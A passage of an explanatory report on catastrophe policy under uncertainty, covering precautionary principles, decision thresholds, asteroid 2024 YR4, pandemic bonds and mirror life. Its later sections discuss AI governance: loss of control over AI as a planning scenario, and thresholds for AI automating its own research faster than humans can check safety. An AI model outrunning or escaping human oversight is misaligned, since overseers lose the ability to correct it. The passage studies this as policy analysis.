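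Politicians sometimes cite the prospect of better science as a reason to wait, but it can equally be a reason to act now. Suppose a new virus is spreading abroad and will arrive unless the border is closed. It has a 10% chance of being severe, which would cost the country 100, and is otherwise harmless. Closing the border for a month costs 5, and by the end of the month scientists will know how dangerous the virus is. Keeping the border closed after that costs another 20. Leaving the border open has an expected cost of 10, while closing it for a month and keeping it closed only if the virus proves severe has an expected cost of 7.

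| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the border open | 10 |
| Wait a month for the evidence, by which time the virus is inside | 10 |
| Close now, and reopen after a month if the virus is mild | 7 |
| Close now with no prospect of learning more, and stay closed | 25 |

Closing the border is worthwhile here only because the government expects to learn something. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* argues that lockdowns and border closures are easier to justify early, on incomplete information, than after a disease has spread too far to contain.

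In both examples, the better choice is the one the government can undo. It can still release the gene drive next year or reopen the border next month, but it cannot remove a virus that has become established in the population. Many real decisions are harder because both mistakes are partly irreversible. For example, a government cannot recover money spent on a sea barrier or quickly reverse a rise in sea level. Option value then gives a reason to wait and a reason to act, and the better choice depends on the size of each loss.

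Keeping choices open also costs money. The Environment Agency needs rights to land for every long-term option until it chooses one, and its two search areas for a new barrier cover 4 and 7 square kilometres of an estuary where land is in high demand. If it waits too long to secure a site, somebody else may build there and rule out that option.

### Applying these methods to catastrophes

Robust decision making needs a model that can produce the disaster, because its thousands of runs vary the model's numbers but not its structure. A model of power stations that omits the computers controlling them will never show the sudden collapse that the link between the two makes possible, however many times it is run. British pandemic planners had a similar problem. Simulating more influenza pandemics would not have shown them the need for mass testing if every run assumed that nothing would slow the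 disease.

Analysts also choose how far the simulated futures extend, and a defensible limit can still leave out the worst cases. A study by Britain's Met Office and the University of Bristol projected that the sea around Britain would rise by 0.4 to 0.6 metres by 2100. It also considered a worst case in which unstable ice sheets raised the sea by more than 15 metres by 2300, according to Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026). None of the Thames options could keep London dry at that level. A plan that runs to 2100 can reasonably exclude that case, but doing so is still a judgement about what matters. With a fat-tailed risk, the futures beyond the limit may account for most of the expected loss.

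The choice of scenarios also reintroduces probabilities. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by FEMA, the US emergency agency, involved terrorism. If planners score a capability by the share of scenarios in which it helps, one that is useful only against terrorism scores 80%. This is the same result as assuming an 80% chance that the next disaster will involve terrorism, even though nobody has stated a probability.

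Their own study is one of the few to apply this kind of planning to global catastrophes. It covers four threats: loss of control over AI, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the use of AI to concentrate power. To avoid a lopsided set of scenarios, the researchers defined three yes-or-no features in advance, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They then rated what a government could do in each scenario and compared the priorities under five decision rules. One rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects. Another counts only capabilities that have no substitute in the worst cases.

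Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If that result holds, a government could start on both before settling how much risk it is willing to accept. But the ranking changed when only decisive measures counted: mobilising institutions was then useful in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use rose to 32%. The results are very preliminary, because the researchers did the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and rated each at most twice. Their method is an improvement because it makes the selection of scenarios visible, but it cannot make the selection neutral. They gave every scenario equal weight and preferred the more severe one when several fitted the same combination.

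A robust policy must also be acceptable in nearly all the futures considered, and for the worst catastrophes there may be no such policy. If the city council accepts no cost above 60, both hedging and full protection meet that standard in the first three futures, but no policy does in the fourth. The council must then relax its standard or leave out the fourth future. Leaving it out is tempting because it makes the analysis look much tidier.

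Adaptive pathways also require a threat that develops slowly enough for people to measure it, decide and build. Seas usually rise slowly enough, and a review every five years is frequent enough for an estuary, but a new virus could spread around the world between two reviews. The approach could also suit the gradual weakening of food reserves or state finances, which makes many catastrophes worse. Someone must keep paying for the measurements, though, and Mengesha warns that without steady funding, live indicators become occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

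## Precautionary measures and the case against them

When a threat develops too fast for an adaptive pathway, the first clear evidence of harm may be the catastrophe itself, so a government has to decide whether to restrict an activity before anyone has shown that it is dangerous. The precautionary principle permits or requires protective action at that stage. It grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, and many versions now exist. The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that each version specifies a kind of harm, a level of evidence, and an action that follows when both are present.

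### Two versions compared

More than 170 governments took part in the 1992 Earth Summit that produced the Rio Declaration. The Wingspread statement came from a meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists in Wisconsin in 1998.

| Part | Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Wingspread statement |
|---|---|---|
| How bad the harm must be | "Serious or irreversible" damage to the environment | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
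| How much evidence is needed | Less than full scientific certainty | Some links between cause and effect may remain unproven |
| What follows | Governments may not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Someone should take precautions, and those who want the activity bear the burden of proof |

Suppose a company wants to sell a new solvent, and one laboratory has found that it makes fish ill. Under Principle 15, a minister cannot refuse to act merely because the study is unconfirmed, but may still decide that the damage would be minor or that a ban would cost too much. Under the Wingspread statement, the study is enough to require precautions, and the company has to show that the solvent is safe.

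Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is hard to object to because it rules out only one bad argument for delay, that full scientific certainty is lacking. The Wingspread statement gives clearer instructions but is much easier to trigger. Neither sets a minimum level of evidence, so a determined opponent of almost any technology could invoke the Wingspread statement.

### A rule that forbids everything

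The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because it forbids action and inaction alike. It would forbid nuclear power because of the risk of a serious accident, and coal power because the smoke kills people and the carbon dioxide warms the planet. It would also forbid doing without the electricity, because that would endanger people's health.

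Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They pay attention to new or vivid dangers, but see no one as responsible for the harm from leaving things as they are. Jonathan Wiener, another legal scholar, and his colleagues found some evidence of this selectivity when they compared European and American regulation of 100 risks, drawn from a list of nearly 3,000. Neither side was consistently more cautious, and each was strict about some risks and relaxed about others.

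Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 by restricting the principle to a narrow set of cases. He took the restriction from John Rawls's discussion of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For the city council with three possible futures for its sea defences, maximin selects full protection because it costs at most 50, while hedging could cost 60. The council would spend 40 more in the mild future to save 10 in the severe one. This is excessive caution, and Rawls accepted maximin only when decision makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic.

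Sunstein objected that a rule limited in this way is close to trivial. If people give up little by being careful and could lose everything by being careless, they hardly need a principle to decide what to do. The objection is logically fair, but in practice people disagree about whether the conditions hold, and they can at least use Gardiner's list to work out what to argue about.

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), kept a broader precautionary rule and added a consistency test, under which the rule that supports a precaution must not also forbid it. Suppose a rule forbids any activity with a scientifically plausible path to mass death. If closing nuclear plants means burning more coal, and the extra warming has such a path, the rule cannot justify the closures. It might still justify replacing the plants with wind power. If the rule forbids every option,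 the analyst has set the standard of evidence too low or asked for too much safety, and must revise the rule. Among the precautions that pass, Steel prefers the one with the least harmful side effects. His approach answers the objection that precaution leads to paralysis, although two analysts may revise the rule in different ways and reach different answers.

Sunstein himself proposed a precautionary principle for catastrophic harm, with versions of different strength. Under the mildest, regulators would count the full expected loss from an unlikely catastrophe, which people tend to neglect. Under a stronger version, they would spend somewhat more than the expected loss, as householders do when they buy insurance. When nobody can assign probabilities, regulators may aim to eliminate the worst outcome, but only after checking what this would cost and whether it would create a catastrophic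 risk of its own. This position is close to that of precaution's defenders, who mostly disagree with Sunstein about how often the cautious option is safer.

### Precautions that create new risks

Wiener has argued since the 1990s that precautions, like medicines, have side effects. He advises regulators to compare the risk that a measure reduces with the risks it creates, and to look for measures that reduce both.

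Solar geoengineering is an extreme case. Aircraft would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. The particles fall out within a year or two, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so someone has to keep spraying. If the particles were hiding 1°C of warming and the flights stopped, most of that warming could return within about a decade, up to four times the present rate of roughly 0.25°C per decade. Farmers and ecosystems would have very little time to adapt. The 2024 scan of global catastrophic risks ranked this termination shock fifteenth.

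Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that such a shock would be fairly easy to avoid. Spraying would be cheap enough for several countries to keep spare aircraft, and they would have months to resume before temperatures rose much. This backup would fail if a disaster disabled all of these countries at once. Aaron Tang and Luke Kemp, whose study appears in Beard and Hobson (2024), *An Anthology of Global Risk*, consider this latent danger the greatest concern. A nuclear war or a severe solar storm could stop the flights, and survivors would face rapid warming on top of the original disaster. Tang and Kemp judge that a small, well-coordinated programme would add negligible risk, but that relying heavily on the technique would be imprudent.

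A strong precautionary principle is of little use in deciding whether to spray particles to mask warming, because it forbids both the spraying and the warming. Gardiner's version does not settle the question either, since either choice could have unacceptable results. Cutting emissions is the kind of measure Wiener recommends, because it reduces both the warming and the amount of it that particles would have to mask.

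### How often precaution was a false alarm

Critics of precaution have compiled long lists of scares that came to nothing. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked 88 such cases for a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated a risk and later evidence showed the risk was not real.

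Only four of the 88 cases met that test. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread, and some of them developed a paralysing nerve disease. Regulators restricted the sweetener saccharin after it caused tumours in rats, through a mechanism that does not operate in people. The other two cases were food irradiation and a feared return of a fungal blight in American maize. The remaining 84 included real dangers, unsettled scientific disputes, warnings that no government had acted on, and cases where a precaution had replaced one risk with another.

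The review shows that the critics' lists are poor evidence, but it cannot give a rate of false alarms because its 88 cases are critics' allegations, not a sample of all the precautions governments have taken. It therefore does not show that 95% of precautions are justified. If regulators stopped a harmless product before anyone sold it, there would be little evidence of their mistake, and probably nobody would list it. An unsettled dispute may also turn out to be a false alarm later.

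Precautions against catastrophes can be worth taking even if false alarms are fairly common. If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 when the danger is real, taking it breaks even with 99 false alarms for every real threat. But this assumes that the cost stays at 1. If each false alarm makes the public less willing to comply, or if the precaution itself harms people, the break-even point is far fewer false alarms per real threat.

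### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have these the other way round. Immune systems recognise and break down microbes using molecules that fit the microbes' shape, so they might largely fail against a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it either. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with few natural checks.

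In a warning published in *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence of safety emerged, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Some of them had a stake in the research, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up her own work towards a mirror cell. The group did not ask anyone to stop making mirror molecules, which could become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

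Mirror life fits Gardiner's conditions unusually well. Nobody can state the probability of disaster, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and researchers can pursue most of the medical benefits with mirror molecules alone. Waiting for proof makes little sense because the decisive experiment would require building the organism. Stopping now would also cause little economic disruption, because no industry depends on mirror life yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says that scientists might be able to create it in ten to 30 years.

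John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, says "pretty much everyone agrees" that mirror life is a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) quotes him in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* but adds that preventing it is harder than it seems. The main difficulty is deciding where research should stop. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would let chemists make mirror drugs in quantity but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror enzymes, has argued against restricting that kind of molecular research.

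On 20 July, the United States Government (2026) adopted the most concrete restriction so far. Its policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category. Agencies may not fund a project that has a "substantial risk" of producing a dangerous result. If a project merely could produce one, an independent body reviews it first. Scientists who fail to report dangerous results can lose federal research money for up to five years.

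The restriction has large gaps. Laboratories that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and the policy acknowledges that stopping all such work would require further legislation. Purely computational work remains eligible for funding in most cases, even if it involves designing new biological agents. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. As of September 2026, no government had banned mirror-life research by law, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over the policy. For now, the world relies mainly on researchers' restraint and funders' refusal to pay for the work. Scientists disagree about whether a ban is needed yet.

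The same policy illustrates Wiener's point about side effects, because it covers far more than mirror organisms. The American Society for Microbiology warned in a public statement that shutting down such broad categories of research would impede the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. 虎嗅网 reports that about half of the 40 projects officials suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the wording is so uncertain that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. A narrow rule on mirror organisms would avoid most of these problems.

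### A delay with no incident behind it

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that, as a precaution, the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No security or safety incident prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic was prepared to extend the delay.

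In precautionary terms, the feared harm is very large, the evidence is a judgement that existing protections are inadequate, and the action is temporary and much less burdensome than a ban. It is still a burden for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead.

Under a waiting period, a company may not use a new leading model for research on better models until some time after training it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that a law begin with 60 to 90 days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which suggest that the delay probably does little to postpone dangerous AI.

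| Measure | Median delay in the AI Futures Project's model |
|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| 60–90 day waiting period throughout | About 2 months until the same point |

Six weeks shrink to a few days because Anthropic continued its other research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that waiting periods of 14 and 60 days would postpone superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 and 126 days respectively. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so this is not independent confirmation.

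Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining could matter a great deal if it prevents thieves from copying the model's weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Postponing capabilities was not its main purpose. The announcement does not show how much safer the model will be, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might simply have moved its computers to another stage of training that was due anyway.

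Amodei's reasons for not stopping altogether resemble Sunstein's objection. He calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose great benefits, such as cures for diseases. If he is right, AI fails two of Gardiner's conditions, because caution gives up a lot and could also lead to an unacceptable outcome. Lifland accepts the danger of a race, but he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

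The disagreement over precautionary measures depends largely on whether others would slow down too. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. A company acting alone can protect its own model from theft, but it has much less influence over when somebody builds a dangerous model.

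### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Sunstein's mildest version tells regulators to count the expected loss from a catastrophe in full. This becomes a problem when the loss is almost unlimited. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if humanity's future could contain 10¹⁶ lives, then reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth

$$10^{-8} \times 10^{16} = 10^{8}$$

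or 100 million lives. On that arithmetic, a project with a barely measurable effect on extinction would outweigh a vaccine certain to save ten million people.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the extreme case Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger demands a wallet and promises in return to use magic powers to save 10¹⁵ people. Even if the victim puts the chance that this is true at one in a trillion, handing over the wallet saves 1,000 lives in expectation. If the victim becomes more sceptical, the stranger can promise to save more people, and the victim may have no good reason to become a thousand times more doubtful when the promise becomes a thousand times larger. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always ranks some tiny chance of a large enough benefit above a guaranteed benefit, however good the guaranteed benefit is.

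Such calculations are also unstable, because handing over the wallet might have a similarly tiny chance of causing a disaster, and nobody can tell which chance is larger. The same applies to a precaution against a very speculative catastrophe, because the precaution might itself cause one in an equally speculative way.

One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, because a healthy middle-aged man has roughly that chance of dying within a day and does not worry about it. But a threshold also discards risks that people are right to take seriously. Aviation regulators require that any fault that would bring down an airliner have a chance of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so a fault with a one-in-a-million chance per hour would cause dozens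 of crashes a year.

Thresholds also lead to odd choices, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown. Suppose a programme is certain to save 1,000 people, and someone offers to reduce its chance of success by 1% of its current value in exchange for saving a thousand times as many. The trade looks excellent, and so does each repetition of it. After about 1,375 trades, the chance of success is one in a million. Anyone who would refuse that final gamble must refuse at least one of the trades, even though each gives up very little probability for a vastly larger benefit. So a consistent decision maker has to accept either fanaticism or an abrupt refusal that is hard to justify. No known theory avoids both without some other serious drawback.

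For many policy decisions, the dilemma matters less than it seems. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, even the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction caused by AI, 0.4%, was far above any sensible threshold. But the probability that one small grant or one week's delay prevents extinction may well be tiny. Dismissing each measure on those grounds would repeat the aviation mistake, since small reductions in risk add up just as small risks do. It is therefore better to apply a threshold to a whole programme of precautions than to each part of it. Even then, a funder comparing a speculative programme with a vaccine must decide how much weight to give a number that is mostly guesswork.

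## Agreed thresholds that turn a warning into action

A forecast is most useful when people have already agreed what they will do if the probability is 1% and what they will do if it is 10%. A trigger is an agreement of this kind. It resembles the signposts in an adaptive pathway, but it can work over days as well as decades.

### Where to set a threshold

Suppose that acting costs C and would avoid a loss of L if the threatened event happened. Someone who acts pays C for certain. Someone who does nothing loses pL on average, where p is the probability of the event. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

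$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

One way to set a threshold is to divide the cost of acting by the loss that acting would avoid, and to act when the probability of that loss is higher than the result. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this the standard cost-loss model and traces it to a 1977 paper. If acting costs 1 and avoids a loss of 200, the threshold is a probability of 0.5%.

When the loss is large compared with the cost, anyone who follows this rule will raise mostly false alarms. At a probability of exactly 0.5%, about 199 of every 200 alarms are false and the policy only breaks even. At 2%, acting on 200 alarms costs 200 and saves 800, although 196 of them are still false. A minister who judged the system by its share of correct alarms would probably shut it down.

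L is only the loss that acting can avoid. If a warning comes so late that an evacuation would save half as much, L falls to 100 and the threshold rises to 1%, so a late warning must be more certain than an early one to justify the same action. Cheap measures have low thresholds. A phone call that costs 0.01 and could avoid a loss of 200 is worth making at a probability of 0.005%.

The rule assumes a well-calibrated forecast, in which events given a 5% probability happen 5% of the time, but an inaccurate forecast does harm only if the error puts it on the wrong side of the threshold. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) gives the same formula but reports how valuable its forecasts could be at many ratios of cost to loss, rather than using the formula to set a working threshold.

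The costs can be as hard to agree on as the probability. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) found that the best time to close a bridge depends on how heavily the analyst weighs deaths, rebuilding and traffic delays, so the paper's threshold holds only for the costs it assumed. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) adds that these costs often differ between groups of people and that a warning needs a decision maker who can act on it. For a global catastrophe, L may be the least certain number. If it could be anywhere from 200 to 20,000 times the cost of acting, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.5% to 0.005%.

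### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Two international bodies share the work of responding to asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), coordinated from NASA, links observatories, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies. The two bodies agreed on three thresholds years before needing them.

| Action | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Notify the UN and the space agencies | Over 1% chance of impact, object over 10 metres |
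| Plan space missions to study or deflect the object | Over 1%, over 50 metres, impact within 50 years |
| Plan for an impact on the ground | Over 10% |

The first real test came with 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that might have struck Earth on 22 December 2032. An impact could have caused severe blast damage up to 80 kilometres away, according to Kofler's *Protecting Earth from the asteroid impact hazard*. Such a regional disaster would fall far short of a global catastrophe, but the case tested procedures that a larger asteroid would also trigger. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs the events for NASA from 36 interviews and about 900 emails.

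| Date | Chance of impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | A survey telescope in Chile discovers the asteroid, two days after its closest approach |
| 27 January 2025 | 1.2% | Three orbit centres, two in Italy and one in California, agree that the chance has passed 1% |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN sends its first formal notification outside an exercise |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The chance peaks |
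| 20 February | Below 1% | New observations rule out most of the paths that lead to Earth |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN sends the all-clear |

The three centres used the same observations but separate methods. In the week before the threshold was crossed, their estimates were 0.5%, 0.89% and 0.99%, close enough to the 1% threshold for the differences to matter. They checked one another's data until all three agreed. At the peak their estimates again differed, from 2.3% to 3.1%, but the response was the same for all of them.

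It was normal for the estimated risk of an asteroid impact to triple in three weeks and then vanish, though it may have looked like a mistake to newspaper readers. Astronomers calculate a long, thin region where an asteroid might be on a given day, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of that region that Earth covers. If the region is 200 Earth-widths long, the chance is 0.5%. New observations shorten the region, and while Earth stays inside it, the chance rises to 1% at 100 Earth-widths and about 3.1% at 32. If the asteroid is going to miss, the region eventually no longer includes Earth, and the chance drops to almost zero.

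In mid-January, Davide Farnocchia of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran simulations that gave a 70% chance that the asteroid's impact probability would rise above 1%. At a meeting on 4 February, according to IAWN (2025), he expected the probability to drop below 0.1% eventually, but warned that a significant risk might remain when the asteroid faded from view in April. It would then be out of view until 2028.

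The threshold for planning space missions was also met, yet SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that the agencies thought it too early to act. NASA reasoned that more observations were coming within weeks and that waiting until May would lose little time. Waiting was sensible because the agencies expected to learn a great deal from those observations. But Borzych also reports a later analysis in which the ideal mission would have launched in December 2025, sooner than present technology allows. Had the risk remained, the lost weeks would have mattered more than they seemed to at the time.

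The biggest missed opportunity came much earlier. Radar can measure an asteroid's distance very precisely, but only while the asteroid is near Earth. NASA's Goldstone radar in California could have observed 2024 YR4 until about 29 December, the day the asteroid reached level 1 on the Torino scale, which rates impact hazards from 0 to 10. Nobody alerted the radar staff, who were away for the holidays. Other telescopes took months to reach the precision that the larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, could have achieved within a week of discovery.

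Borzych therefore recommends automatic alerts at level 1, and NASA tried one for another asteroid in April 2025. Texting a radar crew takes almost no effort, so the cost-loss rule justifies a threshold far below 1%. New telescopes could make such alerts more common, perhaps as often as monthly by some estimates, but a few wasted evenings would still be a small burden.

Other lessons were about people. Wildfires closed the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in January, and the work there depended heavily on Farnocchia, who was at home in Idaho. A new US administration took office a week before the notification, so NASA had to work out whom to tell. Borzych suggests approving basic facts for publication in advance, reserving time on the James Webb Space Telescope and hiring more staff for NASA's small planetary defence office.

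After the all-clear, asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact using Webb observations from 18 and 26 February 2026, and expects the asteroid to pass about 21,200 kilometres above the lunar surface. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) also rules out any impact on Earth for the next 100 years.

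Triggers are easier to set for asteroids than for most other threats, few of which have even two of the following advantages. The laws of motion are known, so the probability of impact comes from physics rather than a panel's judgement. Observatories publish the data within days, so anyone can check it. The asteroid does not change course in response to the warning, and no company or government gains by hiding the threat. In this case, there were also nearly eight years between the discovery and the possible impact.

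### Money before a flood

In July 2020 the UN used a two-stage trigger to send money to families along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh before a flood peaked. Aid agencies would get ready if a global model gave a more than 50% chance of a flow so high that it occurs about once in five years. They would pay if the government's five-day forecast then put the river at least 85 centimetres above its official danger level. The forecasts met the first condition on 4 July and the second on 11 July. The UN's emergency fund had already set aside about $5.2 million and agreed what each agency would do with it.

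The World Food Programme sent about 23,000 households 4,500 taka each, roughly $53, by mobile phone. In *Anticipatory cash transfers in climate disaster response* (2021), Ashley Pople and colleagues surveyed households about three months later and compared recipients with families who had been due to receive the money but missed out, largely for administrative reasons. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. They also lost fewer assets, took on less high-cost debt, and were eating better at the time of the survey.

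The cash was not randomly assigned, so families who missed out may have differed in ways the survey did not capture. The study also compared early cash mainly with no cash, which makes it harder to show that early cash is better than the same cash a month later. Even so, it is unusually direct evidence that acting on a forecast helped people. The sums were small, and a false alarm would have left poor families with $53, so an aid agency would have had little to regret.

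### Money after a pandemic had spread

The World Bank created its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, in which aid arrived months late. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts. Investors received high interest, paid largely by donor governments, and would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The conditions for a coronavirus included at least 250 deaths, at least 20 deaths in a second country, continued growth in cases, and 12 weeks since the outbreak began.

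The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The facility's 12 weeks ended in late March, and an assessment in early April found the growth condition still unmet. The payout of about $196 million for 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each, came on 17 April, when the world had more than two million confirmed cases.

An outbreak that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks, so the waiting period alone made the money too late to help contain one. The facility's bonds also paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, because it hardly crossed the border, although a separate cash fund did contribute. Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked on pandemic risk at the World Bank, warned in 2019 that the bonds' conditions made a timely payout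 very unlikely.

The conditions made more sense for investors, who wanted figures that nobody could dispute and did not want to pay for an outbreak that would fade by itself. Looser conditions would have cost donors more in interest. But the threshold reflected what investors would lose from a false alarm, while countries that had no part in the contract bore the loss from a late payment. The World Bank let the facility close in 2021 and dropped its plans for a successor.

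The flood trigger used a forecast, whereas the pandemic trigger relied on confirmed deaths. Deaths are easier to verify, but they come weeks after the infections that cause them, and a contract that pays only on verified harm will usually pay late.

### A threshold nobody can measure well

All the leading AI developers have committed to frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that reaches a threshold is supposed to receive stronger safeguards. Laws in the European Union and California increasingly require such frameworks, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification.

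One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the speed of AI progress. If AI systems do much of the research on their successors, progress could outrun people's ability to check that the new models are safe. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how Anthropic's July 2026 policy defines the threshold. It is met when the company observes or expects capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI.

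Every part of that definition is open to argument. There is no agreed unit of AI capability, and better chips or more staff could also speed up progress. In May, the independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk from automated research and found its conclusion poorly supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR criticised the sample size, the questions and how the company interpreted the answers.

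The evidence that appeared in November did not settle the matter:

- On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase.
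- The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.
- On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met it, on the basis of expected future models and its overall rate of progress and not of what it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading.

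A range of 1.3 to 3 extends well below and well above a doubling, so even a careful outside study could not establish whether progress had doubled. The baselines also differ. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, a comparison with an earlier period might give a higher figure than METR's. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought the threshold had already been crossed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

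The use of expectations strengthens Anthropic's definition, because a process that speeds itself up could go well past a doubling before anyone had confirmed one. Waiting for confirmation would repeat the World Bank's mistake of waiting for verified deaths. But outsiders can check an observation more easily than a company's expectations about models it has not built. Anthropic also removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help rival developers, a problem astronomers do not face when they publish an asteroid's position.

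### What must follow, and who can waive it

A threshold's effectiveness depends on the action it requires. IAWN had to notify the UN, and did so within two days. Anthropic's policy once committed it to pausing unilaterally in some circumstances, but *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to AI companies' safety frameworks, records that version 3.0 removed this commitment. The training delay that Anthropic announced later in November was therefore voluntary, and different managers might not have chosen it.

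Somebody usually needs the power to waive a trigger, because the people who set it cannot foresee every case. SMPAG, for example, was right to hold off on mission planning. The World Bank's contract, by contrast, left almost no room for judgement, so officials could not release the bond money early even when a pandemic had clearly begun.

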